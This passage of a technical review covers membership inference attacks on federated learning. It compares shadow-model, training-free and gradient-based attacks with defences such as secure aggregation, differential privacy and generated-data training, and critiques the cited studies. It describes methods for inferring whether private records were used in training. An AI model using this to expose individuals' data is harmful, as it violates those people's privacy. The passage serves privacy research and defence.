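The low AUCs don't show that federated models are safe from shadow-model attacks, because the shadow models of Németh and colleagues may have imitated the clients badly. One sign of this is that LiRA did worse than the simple loss threshold, although it usually does better. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024), for example, LiRA was the best of four attacks on a centrally trained CIFAR-10 model and the loss threshold was the worst. Németh and colleagues describe their shadow models as trained on random subsets of the auxiliary data, whereas each client's model began its last round as an average over the whole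 federation. The clients' models had also learned indirectly from the auxiliary records through that average.

Averaging three attacks also understates the risk, because a real attacker would use whichever works best. Here, even the best attack was weak. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, each attack found roughly 0.1% of members on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. But none of them used the model's parameters or earlier training rounds, which a server can see. The reported figures are also averages over clients, which can hide a small client that leaks much more.

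The models were also tiny. The federation in *Res-MIA* likewise had ten clients and used CIFAR-10, but its network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters. A plain loss attack on its final global model had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.526 for the same kind of attack on the large clients of Németh and colleagues. The two federations also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

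### What it costs to copy a federation

If ten clients each make one pass over their data in each of 150 rounds, they make 1,500 passes. An attacker training 16 shadow models, each in a full copy of this federation, would need 24,000 passes. With 256 shadow models, the number Carlini and colleagues used, the attacker would need 384,000.

The attacker can avoid most of this computation by copying only the target client. If it starts from each round's global model, a shadow model takes 150 client passes, so 16 take 2,400. However, those global models already contain traces of the target's records. Only a full copy of the federation shows how the models would have developed without the suspect record.

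For image classifiers of moderate size, even full copies are practical to train. Bai and colleagues trained 128 centralised ResNet-18 models in 30.7 hours on a server with consumer graphics cards, or about 14 minutes each. Sixteen copies of a ten-client federation with the same network might take roughly half a day. For language models, training computation rises steeply with size because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times tokens. If the data grow in proportion to the model, a model a hundred times larger takes about ten thousand times the computation.

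Data can limit a shadow-model attack more than computation does. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that split a set of satellite images at random 32 times, trained a model on one part of each split, and attacked each model using the other 31 as shadow models. The larger federation had 20 clients, 10 rounds and 4 local passes per round, or 800 client passes per run and 25,600 for all 32. An outsider could not do this, because it requires a large pool of records like the clients' own. The method suits a federation that wants to measure its own leakage before releasing a model. Jebreel and Sánchez also recommend LiRA mainly for auditing, as a way to rank records by risk.

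### Sharing work between shadow models

Bai and colleagues' mixture of experts saves computation because its 256 possible shadow models, each a path through the network, together contain only about as many parameters as four ordinary networks. Each interchangeable block lies on 64 of those paths, so training on a record changes the record's own path and every other path that shares a block with it.

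The drawback is that each path is trained on few records of its own. If 40,000 training images are divided among 256 paths, each path gets about 156. Bai and colleagues therefore train the selected paths further on a common sample. On CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 28% of members at a 1% false positive rate when this sample had 1,000 images, and 41% when it had 3,000.

The main saving they report is relative to 128 ordinary shadow models, but an attacker can do nearly as well with far fewer. The table compares the two methods when both use the same amount of computation, again by the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%.

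| Cost, in ordinary shadow models | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | 34% | 44% | 46% | 49% |
| Models with shared parts | 42% | 48% | 50% | 53% |

Using 16 separate models instead of 128 lowers the share found from 55% to 49%, and sharing parts among the 16 raises it to 53%. Sharing helps most when an attacker can train only four models.

The method loses some accuracy compared with 128 separate models, and the loss depends on the network. For WideResNet, a large network, the time fell from 153.6 to 14.5 hours and the share of members found fell from 50% to 48%. For VGG16, an older design, the time fell from 24.3 to 3.1 hours and the share fell from 36% to 31%.

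Bai and colleagues tested only centrally trained targets. In a federation, a round-by-round shadow model has to start from the current global model, so the four blocks in each layer would all start as copies of the same block. That would reduce the variety among shadow models that LiRA needs.

### Attacks without shadow models

*Res-MIA* avoids training altogether. The attacker lowers an image's resolution in steps, restores it to its original size each time, and records the model's confidence in the class it first predicted. The idea is that a model recognises its training images partly by fine detail, so its confidence should fall faster on members when the detail disappears. With $c_k$ for the confidence after *k* of *K* steps, the score is

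$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_{k-1} - c_k) = \frac{c_0 - c_K}{K}$$

The attack had an AUC of 0.88 against the federated ResNet-18, compared with 0.75 for the loss threshold. It needed six predictions per image, which took 19 milliseconds.

There are reasons to doubt this result. The intermediate confidences cancel out of the score, so it does not depend on how fast confidence declines, and two predictions would be enough to compute it. The paper says that five halvings reduce a 32-by-32 image to a single pixel, which becomes a plain square in the image's average colour when restored to full size. The score is then the confidence on the original image minus the confidence on that square, and it is hard to see why the square should improve the attack so much.

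The paper's own test of the restoring step does not fit this description. Repeating pixels and blending neighbouring ones both turn a single pixel into the same plain square, so the choice between them should have made almost no difference, but the attack's AUC was 0.88 with repeating and 0.72 with blending. Several entries in the reference list also don't match the works that the text describes. Someone would need to reproduce the attack before its AUC could count as evidence.

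Even taken at face value, the results show an imprecise attack, which wrongly flagged 19% of non-members when it found 80% of members. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, only about 4% of the candidates it flagged would be members. The paper reports no result at a low false positive rate and no comparison with a shadow-model attack.

### Large language models

Strong shadow-model attacks work only moderately well on language models trained in the ordinary way. When Hayes and colleagues trained models on 20 tokens per parameter in one pass over the data, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training set were actually in it. More shadow models would not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

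Repeating the training data raised the attack's AUC considerably. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.62 after one pass over the full dataset, but 0.74 after two passes over half of it, which is the same amount of training. Against a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. At the lowest false positive rates, however, the attack found fewer members after the later passes.

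Federations usually fine-tune an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) cites studies that consistently found that fine-tuned models leak more than pretrained ones, because fine-tuning uses small datasets and often makes several passes over them. To save computation, clients often freeze the original model and train only a small set of added parameters, for example with LoRA. Training fewer parameters may reduce memorisation, but it does not eliminate leakage.

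Fine-tuning also gives the attacker a ready-made reference model. The pretrained model normally has not seen the clients' records, and in a federation every participant receives it at the start. Comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions with the pretrained model's helps to separate members from texts that are easy to predict. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) includes five attacks that use the pretrained model in this way, and reports an AUC of up to 0.775 under cautious fine-tuning settings, though its models were not trained in a federation. A single reference model cannot show how much scores vary between training runs, so it replaces only part of what LiRA's shadow models provide.

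Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, use the algebra of the gradient instead. Their attacker is a server that receives the gradient of a single batch of texts from each client. Suppose a trainable layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix *W*. Let *X* hold the inputs, with one row of *n* numbers for each token in the batch, and let *A* record how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient is

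$$\nabla W = X^{T}A$$

so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the rows of *X*. If the batch has fewer tokens than *n*, these sums fill only part of the *n*-dimensional space, and the inputs themselves lie in that part.

To test a text, the server runs it through the model up to this layer to get a list of numbers *f*. It then finds the point closest to *f* in the subspace the gradient spans, and adds up the differences between the two. For a member, the total should be almost zero. In three dimensions, for example, the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane. A member such as (1, 0, 0) lies in that plane, while an unrelated text at (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.8 away from it.

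Deng and colleagues tried this on four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, in federations of 30 clients with batches of 16 texts. The AUC was 1.000 for every model on two datasets of short sentences, between 0.88 and 0.94 on short restaurant and business tips, and between 0.73 and 0.87 on long film reviews, which contain more tokens and so fill more of the space. *FedMIA*'s attack, which uses other clients as references and was designed to collect evidence over many rounds, had an AUC of at most 0.56 on the two largest models.

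A larger model can help this attacker because it usually represents each token with more numbers, which leaves more of the representation space empty. But the trend was not uniform, and on the film reviews the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest AUC of the four.

The near-perfect scores need some qualification:

- **The test was small.** It used 100 members and 100 non-members. Finding no false positives among 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, far above 0.1%.
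- **The server must already have the exact text.** A paraphrase produces different numbers.
- **Larger batches weaken the attack.** With the largest model, the AUC was 1.000 for up to 64 sentences per batch, but between 0.64 and 0.96 for 1,024, depending on which part of the network the clients trained.
- **Noise weakens it too.** The abstract says the attack remains effective under strong differential privacy. But when clients added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.58. The model's accuracy also fell, from about 91% to 51%.

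Federated averaging would probably also make the attack harder, because a client would return the combined result of many batches, whose inputs might span the whole input space. Many common optimisers also rescale each parameter's gradient separately, so the returned change would no longer be a weighted sum of the inputs.

### Federations without a server

In a peer-to-peer federation, clients send their models directly to each other. In gossip learning, for example, each client repeatedly exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. No single party sees every client's model, but a neighbour may receive an individual client's model, which only the server receives in an ordinary federation. Imitating that client may be harder, because its next model starts from an average that can include models the attacker never saw. *FedBGS* (2026) argues that gossip alone gives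 too little privacy, especially between organisations, and adds noise to the training. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026) proves that, under its protocol, no other participant can work out a protected client's starting values or narrow them to a finite range. The proof requires that the client has at least two neighbours in a connected group, and that all participants follow the protocol and do not collude. It does not rule out membership inference, since an attacker can find one answer more likely than another without excluding any value.

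## Defences and the part of the attack each one blocks

Defences differ in which of the attacker's requirements they block. A server that imitates one client needs access to that client's individual model. Every membership attack needs a detectable difference between members and non-members, and for attacks that use class labels, the attacker must also know which classes a client holds.

### Hiding individual updates

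With secure aggregation, the server learns the sum of the clients' updates but none of the updates themselves. In the version that Zheng and Li describe, each pair of clients *i* and *j* in a round agrees on a random number $r_{ij}$ for every parameter. Client *i* then sends

$$\tilde{\theta}_i = \Big(\theta_i + \sum_{j>i} r_{ij} - \sum_{k<i} r_{ki}\Big) \bmod \Theta$$

where Θ is a fixed bound at which the values wrap round, like the hours on a clock. Each random number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9 for some parameter, the bound is 100, and the random numbers are $r_{12}=30$, $r_{13}=50$ and $r_{23}=20$. The clients send 85, 97 and 39. These add up to 221, which wraps round to 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9. The 97 by itself could stand for any value.

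Secure aggregation blocks attacks in which the server compares clients or follows one client's model from round to round, including source inference and shadow models that imitate a single client. In the federation of medical centres that Raggio and colleagues attacked, it reduced an almost perfect attack to about the level of guessing.

A dishonest server can get around secure aggregation by filling a round with fake clients alongside the target. It knows the fake clients' updates, so it can subtract them from the sum to recover the target's. Zheng and Li therefore left secure aggregation out of their experiments and recommend other defences. But this attack requires every other client in the round to be fake or to collude, which is easier to arrange among anonymous phones than among hospitals that know each other.

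Secure aggregation leaves the global model visible to participants, who need it to train. The GAN method uses only that model from the federation, so it should work equally well with or without secure aggregation, though this is inferred from how the two methods work, not from a test. Secure aggregation could even help the version in which the attacker feeds forged images back into the training, because the server receives only sums and has little chance of identifying which client uploads the forgeries.

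### Limiting what one record or client can change

Differential privacy limits what the global model itself can reveal. Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026), in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets *D* and *D′* and any set *S* of possible results,

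$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Neighbouring datasets differ by one record under record-level privacy and by all of one client's data under client-level privacy. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001.

The usual way to achieve differential privacy is DP-SGD, which caps the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise in every training step. Clients can run DP-SGD themselves, which also protects them from the server. Alternatively, a trusted server can add noise once to the combined update, which usually reduces accuracy less.

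A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *D* contain the suspect record and let *D′* be the same dataset without it. Let *S* be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to call the record a member. The probability that training on *D* gives a model in *S* is then the true positive rate, and the probability that training on *D′* does so is the false positive rate. Substituting them into the definition gives

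$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta$$

The bound holds for each record and therefore also for the average over many records. It covers every attack that works from the protected output, including attacks with shadow models or generators, because further computation cannot weaken the guarantee. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it allows the following:

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Largest possible share of members found |
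|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 100% |
| 200 | about 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 100% |

At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, even the best attack finds fewer than three members in a thousand when ε = 1. When ε = 200, the formula gives an upper limit of about 7 × 10⁸³, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 1. The guarantee no longer limits the attack once ε passes 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. A model trained with a larger ε may still resist attacks well, but only experiments can show whether it does.

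Client-level privacy is much harder to achieve than record-level privacy. In the analysis by Tran and colleagues, the noise needed for record-level privacy is the noise needed for client-level privacy multiplied by the chance that a client includes a given record in a batch. If that chance is 1%, client-level privacy needs 100 times as much noise for the same ε. Tran and colleagues test only record-level privacy. Their experiments had six clients, about three of which took part in each round, so client-level noise would have had to hide one client's contribution of about a third of each combined update.

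### The NIST genomics test

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited outsiders to attack federated models trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that scored highest overall for membership inference. Four clients had trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker acted as a server colluding with one client, and could only query the clients' models. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to name the client that had trained on it or answer that none had.

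The attacker had at most 95 possible members per client, too few to train useful shadow models. De Carvalho Bertoli instead trained seven simple classifiers on the models' predictions and used an eighth to combine their scores with the loss. The attacker knew the membership of the colluding client's records, so these served as training examples for the eighth.

| | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
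| Correct answers on the 73 records | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Best result of any other attack | 30% | 29% | 27% |
| Members found, combined attack | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Members found, loss-based attack | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the global model | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

With ε = 10, the attack did no better than random guessing, which would have been right about 26% of the time. With ε = 200, it still answered 28 of 73 correctly (38%), but its lead over the next-best attack was not statistically significant.

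The two rows on members found come from a separate test on the colluding client, at a false positive rate of at most 1%. That client had only 13 members, so the 31% at ε = 200 is four records. The seven simple classifiers had apparently also trained on all 13 with the label "member", which may have inflated the result. The paper calls the loss-based attack LiRA, but the attack trained no shadow models, so its failure at ε = 200 does not show that the real LiRA would fail.

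The models with and without noise also used different optimisers and kinds of normalisation, so the noise may not have caused the whole fall in attack accuracy between the first two columns.

The bottom row comes from a simulation that de Carvalho Bertoli ran over 50 rounds, in which every client had similar data. With ε = 10, the global model was about as accurate as guessing among the four colours in some settings, and its accuracy never exceeded 47%. A model that has learned almost nothing has little to leak, so the attack's failure at ε = 10 is weak evidence that a useful model could be protected to the same degree. On this task, the federation could get a working model only by giving up formal protection. Even at ε = 10, the bound does not rule out an attacker finding every member at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

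### Cheaper noise with a pretrained model

Tran and colleagues report much smaller losses with their method, FedPower, which fine-tunes a pretrained language model using LoRA. For each large weight matrix, LoRA trains two small matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product to the large matrix. Averaging the clients' *B*s and *A*s separately gives the wrong result. If one client has *B* = *A* = 1 and another has *B* = *A* = 3, the average product is 5, but the product of the averages is 4. Noise added to *B* and *A* makes this worse, because the errors multiply.

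The FedPower server first multiplies each client's pair of small matrices, caps the size of the product, and averages the products. It then splits the average back into two small matrices, adding noise before the last step of the split. At ε = 3, adding the noise after the split instead reduced average accuracy from 85.2% to 60.6%.

The tests used four language tasks, with the data for each split evenly among six clients. They then applied three membership inference attacks to the final model: the original shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues, a loss threshold set with a shadow model, and a loss-based attack similar to offline LiRA.

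| | No noise | ε = 9 | ε = 6 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy, FedPower | 89.5% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 85.2% |
| Model accuracy, separate averaging | 88.0% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the attacks | up to 61% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

FedPower lost 4.3 percentage points at ε = 3, while the soybean model became useless at ε = 10. Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference, because the language model had already learned most of what the task required and the noise affected only a small adjustment. The amount of data probably matters too, because the noise has to hide one record's effect, and that effect is a smaller part of the total when there are more records.

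The attacks were weak even without noise, but the attacker saw only the finished model, while insiders would see every round. The server would also see the clients' matrices before adding any noise, so clients have to trust it completely. Secure aggregation cannot easily remove the need for this trust in FedPower, because the server has to multiply each client's two matrices before adding up the results.

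The values of ε in the table may also be too low, which would mean the real protection is weaker than stated. The proof assumes that a record can enter only one batch per round, but the algorithm allows a client to train on several. The proof also treats the maximum size of an update as the maximum difference between two updates, but two updates of size *C* that point in opposite directions differ by 2*C*.

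Noise reduces model accuracy much more when small clients train from scratch. Zheng and Li gave 100 clients 500 records each and applied DP-SGD on every client, with ε set to 5 or 10 per round. When all clients had similar data, the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.0% to 54.5%, but the global model's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 36.3%. On CIFAR-100, the model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 4.3%. Privacy loss also accumulates over the rounds. If a client takes part in 16 rounds at ε = 5, simple addition gives a total ε of 80. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the formal guarantee may still place no useful limit on the attack at low false positive rates.

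### Defending as a group

Clients can also reduce memorisation without a formal guarantee. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies federations in which only some clients defend themselves. A client that defends itself alone makes its records look more like records that no client trained on, but it can also make them easier to distinguish from other clients' records, which undefended models still memorise.

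In their method, CoFedMID, the defending clients form a coalition and coordinate in three ways:

1. In each round, a member of the coalition trains only on some of its classes. The coalition assigns the classes so that its members overlap little but cover all classes between them. On CIFAR-100, the number assigned to each member falls from 50 to 20 during training.
2. From the tenth round, each member brings back some of the records it left out, choosing those that improve the model most. It penalises overconfident predictions on them.
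3. Members add noise to the last part of their models, chosen to cancel in the weighted average. With two equally large clients, one might add 0.1 to a parameter and the other subtract 0.1.

Most records are used in training about half as often as usual. The cancelling noise resembles secure aggregation, but the server still receives each noisy model. The published formula also adds the same number to all of a client's altered parameters, so a server operator who knew the method might be able to estimate and subtract it.

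Bai and colleagues tested CoFedMID against seven attacks that follow the models across rounds, including two versions of *FedMIA*, in a federation of ten clients training on CIFAR-100. The attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.89 without a defence, from 0.50 to 0.58 with a coalition of two defending clients, and from 0.50 to 0.59 with a coalition of five. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the average share of members found fell from 7.0% to about 1.6% with either coalition. The global model's accuracy was 46% without the defence and fell by one percentage point with two defenders and by three points with five. Local training took about 1.4 times as long on average over three datasets.

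This trade-off compares well with those of the other defences in the same tests. When all ten clients defended themselves, CoFedMID lowered accuracy by four percentage points and DP-SGD lowered it by 16. CoFedMID also worked fairly well when clients had different data. In the most skewed setting, it reduced the AUC of the stronger version of *FedMIA* from 0.96 to 0.66.

But 1.6% is sixteen times the rate of guessing, and not every attack became weaker. With five defenders, one of the seven attacks found 4.2% of members at the strict false positive rate, up from 2.2% without any defence. Bai and colleagues also tried an attacker who identifies the coalition and averages its members' models, which removes the cancelling noise. With five defenders, the stronger version of *FedMIA* then found 5.4% of members, compared with 0.5% when it attacked a single client's model, although Bai and colleagues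 conclude that the defence remains robust. This increase is easy to miss in the AUC, which rose only from 0.51 to 0.55.

The coalition also needs members who trust each other to follow the rules, which is plausible for hospitals under one administration or several devices with one owner.

### Training on generated records instead of real ones

Defenders can use generative models too. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *A Unified Defense Framework Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, presented in February 2026 at NDSS, a security conference, propose that clients upload only models trained on generated records. In each round, a client does the following:

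1. It trains a teacher model on its real records, with a penalty that discourages very confident predictions.
2. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the same records. The encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the record from that list and its class label.
3. It feeds random numbers and class labels to the decoder, which produces new records with known labels.
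4. It trains a student model on these records, using both the labels and the teacher's predicted probabilities, and uploads the student.

The autoencoder minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,y)}[-\log p(x \mid z, y)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where *x* is the record, *y* its label and *z* the list of numbers. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second keeps the lists close to a standard normal distribution, so that random draws from that distribution give plausible records. Since the client supplies the label, it avoids the uncertain labels that trouble an attacker who generates records from the global model.

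The server also measures how much each client's update improves the global model on a validation set, and gives harmful updates little or no weight. This is meant to stop participants from manipulating their updates to make others leak more information. The server must examine each update separately, so this defence cannot be combined with ordinary secure aggregation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on four datasets against six attacks, two of them active. Attack accuracy fell from 62–88% to 49.5–51.1%. The global model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on three datasets and gained 1.8 points on the Texas hospital records. When they removed the other two parts of the defence on the shopping records, leaving only the student models trained on generated records, four attacks were 50–56% accurate, but the active attacks reached 59% and 62%.

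These results are surprisingly good for such a simple generator. The CIFAR-10 generator had one hidden layer in its decoder and described each colour image with 20 numbers, which would normally produce very blurred images. Yet students trained on these images gave a global model with 79.5% accuracy, against 80.2% for ordinary training. Another team would need to reproduce this result before a federation relied on it.

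The main results are also average accuracies, which can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 50.25%, well within the range that Zhang and colleagues report. They did not require their attackers to train shadow models, and their threat model leaves out a curious server, which sees every student separately.

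### What generated records can still reveal

A student model can leak a real record even if it never sees one in training. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* tested several ways of replacing real training images, outside federated learning. It used LiRA with 32 shadow models to attack 500 CIFAR-10 images with wrong class labels, which stood in for the most exposed records in a dataset. Each image was in the training data of half the models.

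| Training method | Model accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 100% |
| Student trained on generated images and a teacher's predictions | 92.1% | 43.4% |
| Images from a diffusion model adapted to the private data | 82.6% | 12.7% |
| Small artificial dataset, started from public images | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 90.4% | 9.3% |
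| DP-SGD, more noise | 83.3% | 0.4% |

The student in the second row leaked information that it had learned from its teacher. The teacher had memorised the mislabelled images, and it responded to some generated images almost exactly as it did to a private image that looked nothing like them. By copying the teacher's predictions on those generated images, the student learned part of what the teacher had memorised.

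Zhang and colleagues' student models also learn from a teacher trained on private records, so they could leak in the same way. Penalising the teacher's confidence may reduce this risk. But unlike the generator in this test, their autoencoder was trained directly on private records, so if it memorised an unusual patient's record, it could reproduce it in the student's training data. The 43% does not apply to ordinary records, which leak less than mislabelled ones, but the patients with the most unusual records most need a defence.

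At similar model accuracy, DP-SGD leaked much less than either method that used a generative model. Only the small artificial dataset leaked less than DP-SGD, but the resulting model was slightly less accurate, and making the dataset took about 40 times as long as ordinary training.

### Adding generated records to real ones

A hospital with few scans might add generated ones to improve accuracy or in the hope of hiding its patients' scans among them. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found in *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* that adding generated images can expose the real ones more. They trained image classifiers on 100 real and 400 generated images per class, again outside federated learning, and then tested attacks on the real images.

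Two models trained on real images alone served as baselines for the mixed model. The first used the same 100 real images per class, and the second used enough extra real images to match the mixed model's accuracy. On a 100-class dataset, with images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, the strongest attack at a false positive rate of 0.1% found 12.0% of members in the first model, 7.9% in the second and 21.2% in the mixed model. The mixed model was more accurate than the first but also leaked more.

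Li and colleagues explain this by the small but consistent differences between generated and real images. Suppose the average features of the two kinds lie a distance *d* apart, and there are λ generated images for every real one. The average of the mixture then lies

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, d$$

from the average of the real images. With four generated images per real one, that is 80% of the way to the generated images. The real images become an unusual minority, and a model tends to memorise unusual records individually.

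The effect of adding generated images depends on the generator. More training data normally reduces memorisation, and this benefit could outweigh the harm when the generated images were close to the real ones. Adding images from one generator adapted to the real data lowered the AUC of a simple attack by 2.0 percentage points compared with training on the same real images alone. A malicious supplier can tamper with a generator to expose more members. In a test on photographs of faces, this raised the share of members found in the chosen class from 4% to 26%.

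The finding also matters to attackers who enlarge a small sample with generated records. Their shadow models may memorise the real records more strongly than the target does, in which case the attack classifier would be trained on clearer signs of membership than the target's outputs contain.

### Hiding which classes a client holds

Zheng and Li's attack still performed well above guessing against DP-SGD when each client held only half of the classes, because noise does not hide a client's classes well. They therefore propose RR-Label. Before training, a client replaces the labels of some of its records with random classes that it does not hold.

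Each cell of the table gives the attack's accuracy first and the global model's accuracy second.

| | No defence | DP-SGD | RR-Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 99.3% / 84.2% | 80.2% / 45.4% | 56.2% / 55.1% |
| Texas hospital records | 91.5% / 52.9% | 71.3% / 39.7% | 55.3% / 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% / 81.0% | 75.0% / 31.4% | 51.8% / 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.0% / 56.7% | 72.7% / 3.0% | 54.8% / 28.2% |

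RR-Label protected better than DP-SGD on all four datasets, and its global model was about as accurate or more accurate. It still lowered accuracy by 13 to 29 percentage points compared with no defence, and it serves no purpose when clients hold all classes in similar proportions.

Zheng and Li tested RR-Label only against the version of their attack that clusters the records' scores, not the shadow-model version. That attack uses the model's confidence in the true label, which RR-Label disturbs. An attacker who knew about the defence could also check the model's confidence in the other labels. If the client keeps the same wrong label for a record throughout training, the model may memorise that label, making the record easier to identify.

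RR-Label may not hide the classes either. As printed, the algorithm changes a label with a probability of 70% to 85% at the settings used, so the client's model would train mostly on labels for classes the client does not hold. An attacker who knew this could reverse the inference. If the printed condition is a mistake and the true probability is 15% to 30%, most labels would still be from the client's own classes. When the client holds half of the classes, the labels would be split evenly between classes it holds and classes it doesn't only if it changed half of them.

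Even a perfect version of this defence would hide only which client holds a class. A participant with a GAN could still learn what the class looks like. It could also do so if the defence were differential privacy for individual records or student models trained on generated records. Client-level differential privacy could prevent this when only one client holds the class, but the global model would then be unable to learn that class well.
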